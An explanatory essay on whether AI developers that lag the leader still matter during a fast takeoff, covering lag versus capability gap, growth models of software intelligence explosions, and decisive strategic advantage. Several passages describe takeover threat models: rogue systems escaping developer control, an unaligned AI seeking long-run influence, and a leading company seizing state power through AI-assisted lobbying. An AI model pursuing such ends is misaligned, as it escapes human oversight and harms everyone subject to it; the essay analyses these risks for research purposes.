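# Whether AI developers who lag behind still matter once the leader reaches transformative capability

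## The question and the terms it uses

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and one company reaches a given level of ability some months before the others. In most industries, companies that lag like this lose some sales but stay in business. AI may be different because AI companies have begun using their models to help build the next ones, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could keep increasing its lead. Researchers in AI safety, economics and international relations disagree about whether the other companies would still matter if that happened.

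In a hypothetical case, one developer has a model that does most of its research. The model proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and helps train its own successor, while human staff set priorities. Another developer's best model can do what the leader's best model could do twelve months ago. Parts of this case already exist. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures published by the AI company Anthropic. AI systems' share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI carried out with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Writing most of the code is much less than doing most of the research, and both figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own work.

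The leader is the developer with the most capable model, and the frontier is that model's level of capability. A follower, or laggard, is a developer whose best model reaches a given capability later than the leader's did. There can be many followers, at different distances behind the leader, and some have the support of a powerful government.

### Measuring a lead

Each developer's models form a lineage, a series in which each model builds on the last and the developer works independently of its competitors. Comparing lineages is more useful than comparing single models, because a follower whose current model looks harmless is usually training another. Independence is a matter of degree, because a follower can gain some of the leader's ability without repeating its research through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

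A developer described as "twelve months behind" may have a twelve-month lag or a twelve-month capability gap. The lag is the calendar time between the leader and a follower reaching the same capability. The capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do than the follower's at the same moment, and people often state it in years of progress at recent rates. The two are equal while AI improves at a steady pace, but the gap exceeds the lag when progress speeds up. The online essay *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. Similarly, if the leader's research ran ten times faster than usual for a year, a follower with an unchanged lag of twelve months would face a gap worth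 ten years of progress at the old rate.

A common measure of progress is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that it has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, with computing power growing about 4.2 times and algorithms improving about 3 times. They also estimate that a thousandfold increase has produced one jump of the size that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models. On those figures, a follower twelve months behind has about a tenth of the leader's effective compute, which puts it a third of one such jump behind. The follower can close that gap with more chips or with better software. The difference matters because employees who leave a company can take their knowledge of its algorithms with them,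 but not its data centres.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot withdraw it after release. A follower that publishes its weights therefore gives everyone, including people no company would accept as customers, the capabilities that the leading models had a year earlier.

### Transformative capability, takeoff and decisive advantage

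Transformative capability means AI's ability to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, including by doing most AI research itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the same comparison for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A report on takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, sets the bar for AGI at about 100% of cognitive tasks. AI might become transformative well short of that. Chan and colleagues expect that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. A leader could then have AI that does its research, and so meet one part of the definition, while the wider economy has changed little.

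Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Writers use "fast" and "slow" for very different lengths of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists his categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would bring much faster growth than the modern world economy has seen. Davidson and colleagues consider a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense very unlikely,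 because computing power is limited and a new model takes around three months to train. They find that takeoff would last months even under very aggressive assumptions. The useful contrast is therefore between a fast takeoff of months and a slow one of many years.

The usual route to the fast kind is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software, the better AI improves the software again, and progress accelerates without more chips. Chan and colleagues describe the result as years of advances compressed into months or less. This would probably start with software because a developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A developer twelve months behind when the leader's explosion begins might reach the same starting point only after that explosion is over.

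The most a lead could give a developer is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* (Sotala, 2016) quotes a definition that requires an actor to hold "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with this capacity might still not dominate the world, because it could be too cautious or too scrupulous to try, or could try and fail. The standard is high enough that a leader able to break into every rival's computer networks would still not meet it if those rivals kept a working nuclear deterrent.

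It also matters whether the holder is a company or a state. In a reply reproduced in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerates. He doubts that a company could do the same. The essay answers that a company would not have to fight its government, because it could gain control from inside through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and perhaps by less lawful means.

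### Three ways a follower can matter

A lagging developer can matter as a rival, a source of danger, or a source of pressure on the leader. Discussions of whether laggards matter often don't distinguish between these roles.

A rival is an actor that can resist the leader or bargain with it. Chan and colleagues point out that the existing checks between states and between companies work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They also say that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. To remain a rival, a follower needs something that the leader fears or wants, and that need not be AI. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed opponent's seemingly harmless activity, though they think a state might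 risk war if the alternative were letting a rival gain a decisive advantage. A Chinese company twelve months behind could therefore be negligible as a company while Washington still had to negotiate with the Chinese government.

A follower's model may be dangerous because people misuse it or because it becomes a rogue system, one that pursues ends its developer did not authorise and is outside the developer's control. In both cases, the follower's absolute level of capability matters more than its position relative to the leader. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it to one recipient at a time. Sotala argues that an AI that is strong in biological warfare and only moderately good at logistics and production might overpower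 humanity without being far superior in general. To do such harm, a follower's system has to beat only the defences that people have actually put in place, not the leader's system.

A follower exerts pressure when the leader would like to slow down, perhaps to test a system it does not trust, but carries on for fear of losing its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model in which two states each choose a policy towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by weighing the expected payoff of a race against the harm of a catastrophe. The result depends on the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty of the technology. For some values of these, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that if it pauses alone, the other will race on to a risky victory. For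 other values, both accept that a race will probably end in catastrophe but fear the rival's first-mover advantage more.

This pressure depends on what the leader believes, so a follower can exert it without racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Yet in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government fund a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

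In the invented case, suppose that the leader's systems could defeat anything the follower attempted, so that the follower is no longer a rival. If the follower's model can guide a moderately skilled person through making a pathogen, and the company publishes the weights, the leader's superiority would not make anyone immune. Or suppose that the leader finds a fault in its newest system and needs fifteen months to correct it. The follower would overtake it in that time if its own pace held, even if it would have no chance in a contest today. A three-month delay would use up only a quarter of the leader's lead, so a long lag can also relieve the pressure on the leader. A follower with good security and unpublished weights, on the other hand, may be a serious rival without being much of a danger.

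### The two positions and what divides them

On one view, a fast takeoff turns a twelve-month lead into a gap that nobody closes. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that the first system to make rapid progress could outpace all others before they had time to respond. Davidson and colleagues write that a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company. Christiano, who doubts the fast-takeoff view, summarizes it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) as "Whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage."

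On the other view, followers remain influential or dangerous. Leads shrink through theft, publication or staff changing employer, and Rendall and colleagues report the argument that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of capabilities could preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields where defence is stronger could improve stability. Some harms also require only a fixed level of capability, which a follower eventually reaches however far ahead the leader is by then.

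Much of the disagreement is about the speed of takeoff. If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead that would have taken thirty years to build in that era takes between about four months and three years, a range that includes twelve months. The two camps also disagree about how much a slightly weaker AI can do. Christiano argues that a slightly worse system would have almost the same military value as an incredibly intelligent one, and would come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a fast takeoff, replies that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have much less than 10% of the effect, as chimpanzees do compared with humans. They were arguing about successive systems, but the same reasoning applies to a developer who lags behind the leader. If Christiano is right, the second-place developer has an AI nearly as good as the leader's,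 but if Yudkowsky is right, that AI may be nearly useless in a contest between them.

Sources also disagree about the leakage of ideas. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws its author's earlier claim that a leader who hoards its discoveries would tend to lengthen its lead. It bases this on a toy model in which a project progresses in proportion to the ideas it can use. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, its stock of private ideas still grows slightly relative to the follower's, but its lead in calendar time shrinks dramatically because both projects can use the public ideas. The essay keeps one argument in the leader's favor, which is that spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades and a whole economy to steal from, while spies during a takeoff might have only months and a single company.

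The offence-defence balance is whether attacking or defending is easier in a given field at a given level of technology. Sotala argues that where attack is easier, a small edge in one crucial field may be enough for a decisive advantage. That favours the leader, who gets the edge first, but the same conditions let a follower do great damage later. Much then depends on how the leader and its allies use their head start, the time defenders have with a new capability before attackers can obtain it. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other more easily in computer security, where both can move at the speed of AI, than in biology.

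Last, the positions differ on whether the leader acts on its lead. A leader with a decisive advantage could shut the follower down, which would end the rivalry and the danger and pressure that come with it. If it left the follower alone, it would still face any harm the follower could cause with its own level of capability. Some who expect the fastest takeoffs think no human will make this choice, because the leading developer will already have lost control of its AI. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay ordinary until an uncontrolled AI killed everyone.

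## Growth models: how a lag in time becomes a gap in capability

Suppose that a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, some months later. It has equally good staff and just as many chips, it makes every discovery for itself, and nobody interferes with it. Let C(t) stand for the leader's capability at time t, counted in years of progress at recent rates, and let L stand for the lag. The follower can do today what the leader could do L months ago, so its capability is C(t − L), and

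capability gap = C(t) − C(t − L).

The right-hand side is the leader's progress over the last L months. A follower with a twelve-month lag therefore trails by the leader's progress over the past year. If the leader made one, three or ten years' worth of progress at recent rates in that year, the gap equals that amount of progress.

While growth is steady, a developer that lags the leader by twelve months stays one year of progress behind. The table below shows a leader that speeds up for three years and then reaches a ceiling, a level of capability that further research cannot raise. The lag stays at twelve months throughout. All figures are invented and given in years of progress at recent rates.

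| End of year | Leader's progress that year | Leader's total | Follower's total | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

For three years the follower seems to fall too far behind to catch up. In the fourth year the leader has little left to discover, while the follower goes through the burst of discovery that the leader had in the third. A year later the two are equal.

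A faster takeoff makes the gap larger, but the follower still catches up a year after the leader stops. If the leader's whole burst took four months and ended at the ceiling, the gap would reach its full size by then, stay there for eight months, and close over the next four as the follower had its own burst. Whether eight months of great superiority is long enough to do something irreversible is a question about strategy that can't be answered with this arithmetic.

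Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a three-year lag is a thousandfold gap, about the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A ten-year lag is a gap of ten billion times, and nobody has experience of two competitors that far apart.

All of this assumes that the follower copies the leader's path. The follower may reach the same capability sooner because it can use other people's ideas, or later because it has fewer chips. The leader may also decide to stop it.

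### Hoarded ideas and public ideas

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, if it began with a lead of between a few months and three years and kept it for a few years. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he retracted the claim that such a lead would tend to lengthen, because he had misjudged how shared ideas affect a lead. He writes that many readers had attacked the claim but, as far as he could tell, none had found the actual mistake.

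His toy model contains several projects that search for ideas. A project that discovers an idea can release it to everyone or hoard it, in which case rivals must rediscover it. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones.

Suppose first that no project shares its ideas, and that each project's stock of ideas doubles every year. The leader has 200 ideas and the follower 100, so the follower is one year behind. A year later the leader has 400 and the follower 200. The difference has grown from 100 ideas to 200, but the follower is still one year behind. This is the accelerating part of the table above.

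Kokotajlo mistakenly measured the lead in ideas and then treated the result as a length of time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 30 ideas a year from all sources. The follower needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If research speeds up tenfold everywhere, the follower gains 300 ideas a year and needs less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would need 900 ideas that the follower lacks.

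Whether the leader can keep its lead as progress speeds up depends on where its ideas come from. If nine-tenths of them are public, as Kokotajlo supposes, its stock of private ideas might grow only from 90 to 120, and at the faster pace 120 ideas amount to a lead of only five months. He concludes that holding a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

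This result helps followers only to a limited extent, because a shorter lead may also be enough. Based on historical comparisons, Kokotajlo still believes that the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. On this view, if the pace rises tenfold, the leader's hoard gives a lead one-tenth as long, but the lead needed is also one-tenth as long, so the speedup doesn't change whether the hoard is large enough to be decisive. When a commenter suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo agreed that there was probably a better model along those lines.

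Another commenter pointed out that leaks through staff and spies may not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinking effect. He also thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage.

The result therefore depends heavily on the share of ideas that the leader finds for itself, which automated research could raise. A company whose own models run most of its experiments might find far more than a tenth of its ideas in-house, and it need not publish any of them. The toy model would then move back towards complete hoarding, where the lag stays constant and the capability gap grows. Leakage that needs no publication, such as distillation, would have the opposite effect.

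*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought, the "dominance doctrine", that makes a much stronger claim. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", so even a small lead at that point would become insurmountable. The paper reports this view without defending it. Its sources for the doctrine include an Anthropic pitch to investors, covered by TechCrunch, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

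In the toy model, the claim is right about the gap in ideas, which grows when everyone hoards and still grows a little when 90% of ideas are public. The claim is wrong about time, since the lag stays constant in the first case and shrinks in the second. It is also wrong about capability if capability has a ceiling, because the leader stops pulling ahead once it can't improve any further. A growing gap doesn't make the lead "insurmountable", because a follower with a constant lag reaches every level that the leader reached, including the level at which the leader looked unreachable. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the follower. Amadori and colleagues include this step in the doctrine, whose supporters expect that the winner could forcibly shut down all other AI programmes.

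### How much progress fits into a year

The size of the gap depends on how much progress the leader can make in its fastest year. Forethought, the research organisation behind Davidson and colleagues' paper, estimates this by simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a developer's AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, every improvement in software adds to the number and quality of the AI researchers, while the number of chips stays the same.

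Three inputs largely determine the results. One is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start. Forethought uses a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. It estimates that software has recently doubled in effectiveness about every three months, so the median speed-up would cut the doubling time to about eleven days.

The next input, which Forethought calls r, is the return to software research. It is the number of times that software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the software supplies more than enough extra research to pay for the next one, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, so progress slows after the initial jump. Forethought's median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The simulation turns r into a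 pace through this rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

Here p measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress, with a median of 0.3. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. At r = 3.6 it takes about 14% less, and at r = 0.4 about 37% more.

If r stayed above 1 forever, the equations would give infinitely good software within a finite time. Forethought therefore adds a ceiling, the third input, and makes r fall towards zero as software approaches it. It puts the distance to the ceiling at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of efficiency, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Forethought estimates that the first AI to automate AI research will need 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It then guesses that the best possible learning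 would be another four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain's, partly because the brain receives little data for its size and spends much of its time on things other than AI research.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. Within one year, the leader makes at least three years of progress in about 60% of runs and at least ten years of progress in about 20%. For a follower that takes the same path twelve months later, these are also the chances that the gap at some point reaches three or ten years of progress. In about 40% of runs, the leader makes three years of progress in four months or less, so even a follower only four months behind would have about a 40% chance of facing a three-year gap.

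These chances apply only if AI has already taken over the research, and only if the developer never pauses to understand its systems, test their safety or consult lawyers. They also assume that more effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has recently. But the simulation leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would add to the leader's progress.

To give an idea of scale, Forethought notes that three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that model from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. For a six-year gap, it uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A developer that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, might end with 30 million that think 120 times as fast and are far more capable than any human. A follower at the start of that process would still have only the original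 30,000.

Much of this gap comes from the initial speed-up and does not require an explosion in the strict sense. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. An eightfold speed-up in software alone therefore produces about four years of total progress, at the recent pace, in each year from the start, even if the pace never increases further. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate without limit can still expect a follower to face a gap of several years, if they accept the initial jump and think progress won't quickly slow down again.

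The inputs are mostly guesses. Forethought lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the model's limitations, says it puts little faith in the specific numbers, and singles out the distance to the ceiling as especially uncertain. The estimate of r depends on a series of judgements. Forethought starts with 1.4, a figure from the research institute Epoch AI, which measured how fast image-recognition software improved as the number of researchers grew. It doubles this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, raises it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run, and cuts it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing. It then cuts r to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that come with each larger generation of hardware, and finally to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. Progress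 accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below, and a different judgement at any one of these steps could move it below 1. Davidson and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50%, while the Forethought paper puts it at about 60%.

Other critics think the result is too high. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than one order of magnitude. At recent rates that is about one year of progress, so a follower twelve months behind would face a gap much like today's. The disagreement may stem partly from different assumptions about how well thinking can replace experiments. In Forethought's equations, enough AI researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power, though with diminishing returns. If some discoveries can't be made without large experiments,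 a shortage of computing power would limit the leader long before a shortage of ideas did.

Forethought also tested two more realistic versions. In one, the developer retrains its models from scratch as it goes, which hardly changes the odds. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 17% to 32%. Forethought suspects the increase comes from the more generous inputs it also used in that version.

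### Chips, factories and the follower's pace

A follower with fewer chips than the leader can't keep to the leader's timetable. Forethought doesn't discuss followers, but its growth equation implies how much slower they would be. With its median inputs, the pace of software progress at a given level of software is proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.3, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would move at half the leader's speed. That counts only the computing power used for experiments. Fewer chips would also run fewer AI researchers, and including this effect raises the exponent to 0.6, which reduces the follower's speed to a quarter of the leader's.

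In the first case, a stretch of progress that took the leader twelve months would take the follower twenty-four, so a follower that started it twelve months behind would finish twenty-four months behind. In the second case, the stretch would take the follower about four years, and it would finish about four years behind. The ceiling would not let such a follower catch up completely. Even with perfect software, a developer that trains its models on a tenth of the leader's computing power has a tenth of the effective compute, a gap of about a year at recent rates.

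Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a related shortage, in which a developer knows how to build a more capable system but lacks the chips, power and data centres to run it. He assumes for illustration that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that available computing power grows by 25% a year. A developer with eight times the computing power it needs for AGI never has to wait for more, and takes about twelve years to get from AGI to superintelligence. A developer with only twice what it needs runs short on the way and takes between fifteen and sixteen years, if the growth compounds continuously. Two developers with identical software could therefore reach AGI on the same day and superintelligence almost four years apart.

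So although software drives progress, developers that already have more computing power have an advantage. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to go fastest for the developer that starts with the most chips and the best algorithms. They think this would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the chips and leading companies. They also describe two other kinds of explosion, which depend on improving or building chips.

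| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest wait in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model: about three months | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Making a large stock of new chips: many months | about 75% | about 18 orders of magnitude |
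| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Building a factory: years | about 90% | about 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 with all the sun's energy |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and their odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The chance of acceleration rises down the table because physical production sustains its own growth more reliably than research does. If robots can build robots and factories, doubling the number of robots doubles how many robots and factories they can build, and any improvement in the robots increases output further.

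Power is spread more widely when the explosion needs more of the physical economy. An AI-technology explosion would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make chips or chipmaking machines. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power stations and construction, and Davidson and colleagues think China and the Gulf states could play a large part. They cite these countries' industrial strength and lighter regulation, and say authoritarian states may be able to save and invest a larger share of their income.

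How useful this is to a follower depends on the software stage. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a software explosion fades after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress then requires better and more numerous chips. The leader would be about three years of progress ahead of a follower that had not started. A follower with a twelve-month lag and enough chips would reach the same plateau a year later, when the leader's first new factories might still be under construction. The two would then compete on industrial capacity, and the follower might have more of it. In their fastest scenario, the software explosion covers six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting technology shortens the time needed to make chips and build factories. The leader could then begin its industrial expansion before the follower had finished the software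 stage, and much of the follower's industrial advantage might already be out of date.

### Models with more than one developer

Forethought simulates a single developer that neither learns from rivals nor teaches them anything. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economies instead. Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware they have to run it. The equation for quality is

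change in the quality gap = head start + λ × quality gap + β × deployment gap.

The head start is an advantage that fades after a set number of months. The term with β represents what the leader learns by using AI more widely. The single number λ includes everything that passes between the blocs, such as imitation, licensing and leaks. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks on its own, halving about every five years at −0.14. If λ is positive, the gap keeps widening because the leader's better AI helps it improve faster.

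A "decisive economic advantage" arises when these feedbacks widen the gap faster than the follower can respond. Sytsma finds that this can happen without an intelligence explosion. Better AI is used more widely, which produces experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. If this cycle is stronger than the forces that spread technology to the follower, even a modest lead grows, although λ is negative.

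Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three, six, twelve and twenty-four months. With a twelve-month head start and investment that adjusts quickly, the two blocs eventually converged in about 21% of runs. In about 57%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, and in the rest the gap grew but stayed smaller. The length of the head start had surprisingly little effect on how often the blocs converged, which ranged from 20 to 24% of runs. A longer head start did make extreme divergence more common, raising the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from about 46% at three months to 62% at twenty-four.

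These percentages are shares of the combinations Sytsma chose to sample, and he warns against reading them as forecasts. He drew λ evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the draws, and within his ranges a positive λ alone is enough to make the blocs diverge. λ was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Most of the result therefore comes from the range he picked for λ, which is uncertain.

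For the upper end of that range, Sytsma's calculation also assumes that only the leader automates AI research, and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up remains as a lasting advantage after ideas have spread. But a follower with a twelve-month lag would automate its own research a year later and get its own speed-up. Sytsma's model shows what happens if the follower never reaches that point, or reaches it too late to matter. It can't show the fourth year of the table at the start of this section, in which the follower has its own burst while the leader slows. Sytsma also notes that if the follower's efforts to catch up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would tend to settle at a very large but finite size.

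In Sytsma's model, a follower's chance of influencing the outcome depends on the source of the leader's advantage and on how early the follower acts. The follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own, with measures such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. When the leader's advantage came from hardware and wide use of AI, a medium-strength package of these measures prevented a hundredfold gap by year twenty in about 68% of cases. When the advantage came from AI improving itself, the same package succeeded in about 6%. Acting earlier helped in both situations, so a follower that waits for proof that it is losing may act too late.

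In Sytsma's model, exchange between developers mostly helps the follower catch up. In Burtsev's, it can also speed up all developers at once. He defines a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It measures how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, after losses in testing and training, relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress amplifies itself when the number is above 1, because each improvement leads to more than one equivalent improvement in the next development cycle, and the effect dies away when it is below 1. The number eventually falls as research approaches its ceiling, so in this model self-amplifying progress ends by itself unless a new kind of AI raises the ceiling.

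A developer's speed does not change this number in the simplest version of the model. A rich leader with many researchers can progress quickly with a value below 1, while a slower developer can have a value above 1. More resources also cannot speed up an explosion without limit, because each improvement helps only once the next model is ready.

Burtsev then connects several developers, so that one developer's improvements make the others more productive. The combined system can amplify itself even if no single developer can do so alone. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each adds 0.5 to the other through published research, shared tools and staff who move between them, the number for the pair is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. If either company cut the other off completely, both would fall back to 0.7 and the explosion would stop.

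Burtsev compares three versions of this network, with strengths that he chose for illustration.

- In the first, a few closed laboratories share little, and the strongest sits exactly at 1. One of them reaches AGI after about ten years and superintelligence about six years later.
- In the second, no developer is above 1 but all share freely. This group reaches AGI slightly sooner although it puts in 20% less effort, and it needs less than three years to get from there to superintelligence.
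- In the third, rival blocs of countries invest more and share unevenly. They reach AGI first, after about nine years, and need about four and a half more.

In Kokotajlo's model, exchange shortens a follower's lag because the follower can use most of what the leader knows. If Burtsev is right, exchange may also start an explosion that no developer could have started alone, so everyone would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. A leader that stops sharing would protect its lead but might slow itself down, unless its own research is already above the threshold.

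In Burtsev's scenarios, the effect of a twelve-month lag depends mostly on how strong the feedback is. With feedback just strong enough to pass the threshold for a while, a single developer takes almost twelve years to get from AGI to superintelligence. A follower one year behind would reach AGI when the leader was only a small part of the way there. With the strongest feedback he considers, the same step takes less than six months, so the leader would have superintelligence about half a year before the follower reached AGI.

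Burtsev writes that no one has yet directly measured how strong this feedback is, how much of it survives the development process, or how quickly research gets harder. He adds that a developer could cross the threshold some time before its progress visibly sped up.

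## Arguments about attack and defence: what a lead can and cannot protect against

Growth models estimate how far ahead a leader could get, but not how much power or safety the lead would give it, which depends on the kind of harm. In a contest, an actor's success depends on its capability relative to its opponent's. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of algorithmic trading, where a program that is only slightly faster than the others can exploit tiny price differences first. The same program would still win if all of them became twice as fast.

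Other harms, such as the release of a deadly virus, require only that an actor pass a fixed capability threshold, however capable everyone else is. The capability gap is the important measure of a lead in a contest, but for these harms it is the lag, because that is how long everyone else has to prepare. A fast takeoff widens the gap, but defenders still have only twelve months to prepare if the lag is twelve months.

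The capability an attack requires can change. When a bank repairs its software, a thief whose program worked last year needs a better one. The leader's lead therefore protects people from a follower only if someone uses it to raise that threshold or to stop the follower from reaching it.

### The advantage of getting there first

Pilz and colleagues start from the falling cost of training AI. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips and better algorithms let poorer actors train a model of a given quality, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let every actor train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

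They then suppose that a model gains a new ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain level. A company with a very large budget reaches that level first. Later a medium-sized company can afford it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large company is far beyond it. In the image example, someone could match the 2017 result four years later with a two-hundredth of the original budget.

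For a while, then, only a few large developers have Capability X. If it is dangerous, they can use this time to prepare, for instance by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. A leader whose models have stopped improving could still run more copies of them than a follower, because it has more computing power. It could also use its systems to watch for dangerous projects. Governments can also help at this stage, since a few large developers are easier to supervise than thousands of small ones.

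This basic model holds each actor's spending constant, but the leaders have spent more and more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. The leader's higher spending widens the capability gap, but it doesn't delay the follower's arrival at Capability X, which depends on the follower's own budget and algorithms. Secrecy does delay it, and OpenAI, which published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019, published almost none for GPT-4.

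The leader can lose its head start in several ways. If it doesn't test its model thoroughly, it may discover a dangerous ability only after releasing the model to the public. It loses the head start entirely if it publishes the model's parameters or lets a spy steal them. The leader may also not be the first to reach the threshold, because some dangerous models are small. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help people develop biological weapons.

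### Copying an opponent's strategy

In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, Christiano (2019) argues more generally that people could compete with dangerous AI. He considers an unaligned AI, one with goals people don't share, that tries to gain influence over the long-run future. He assumes that whatever strategy it uses, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one and gain a similar amount of influence.

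The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Christiano's version is about shares of influence. Suppose that rogue systems control 1% of the world's wealth and computing power, and that people with equally capable AI control the rest. If the best plan for the rogue systems is to build robot factories, people can build them too, and the rogue share should stay near 1%. Similarly, a leader could copy any plan a follower adopted to overtake it, and would have more resources to carry it out.

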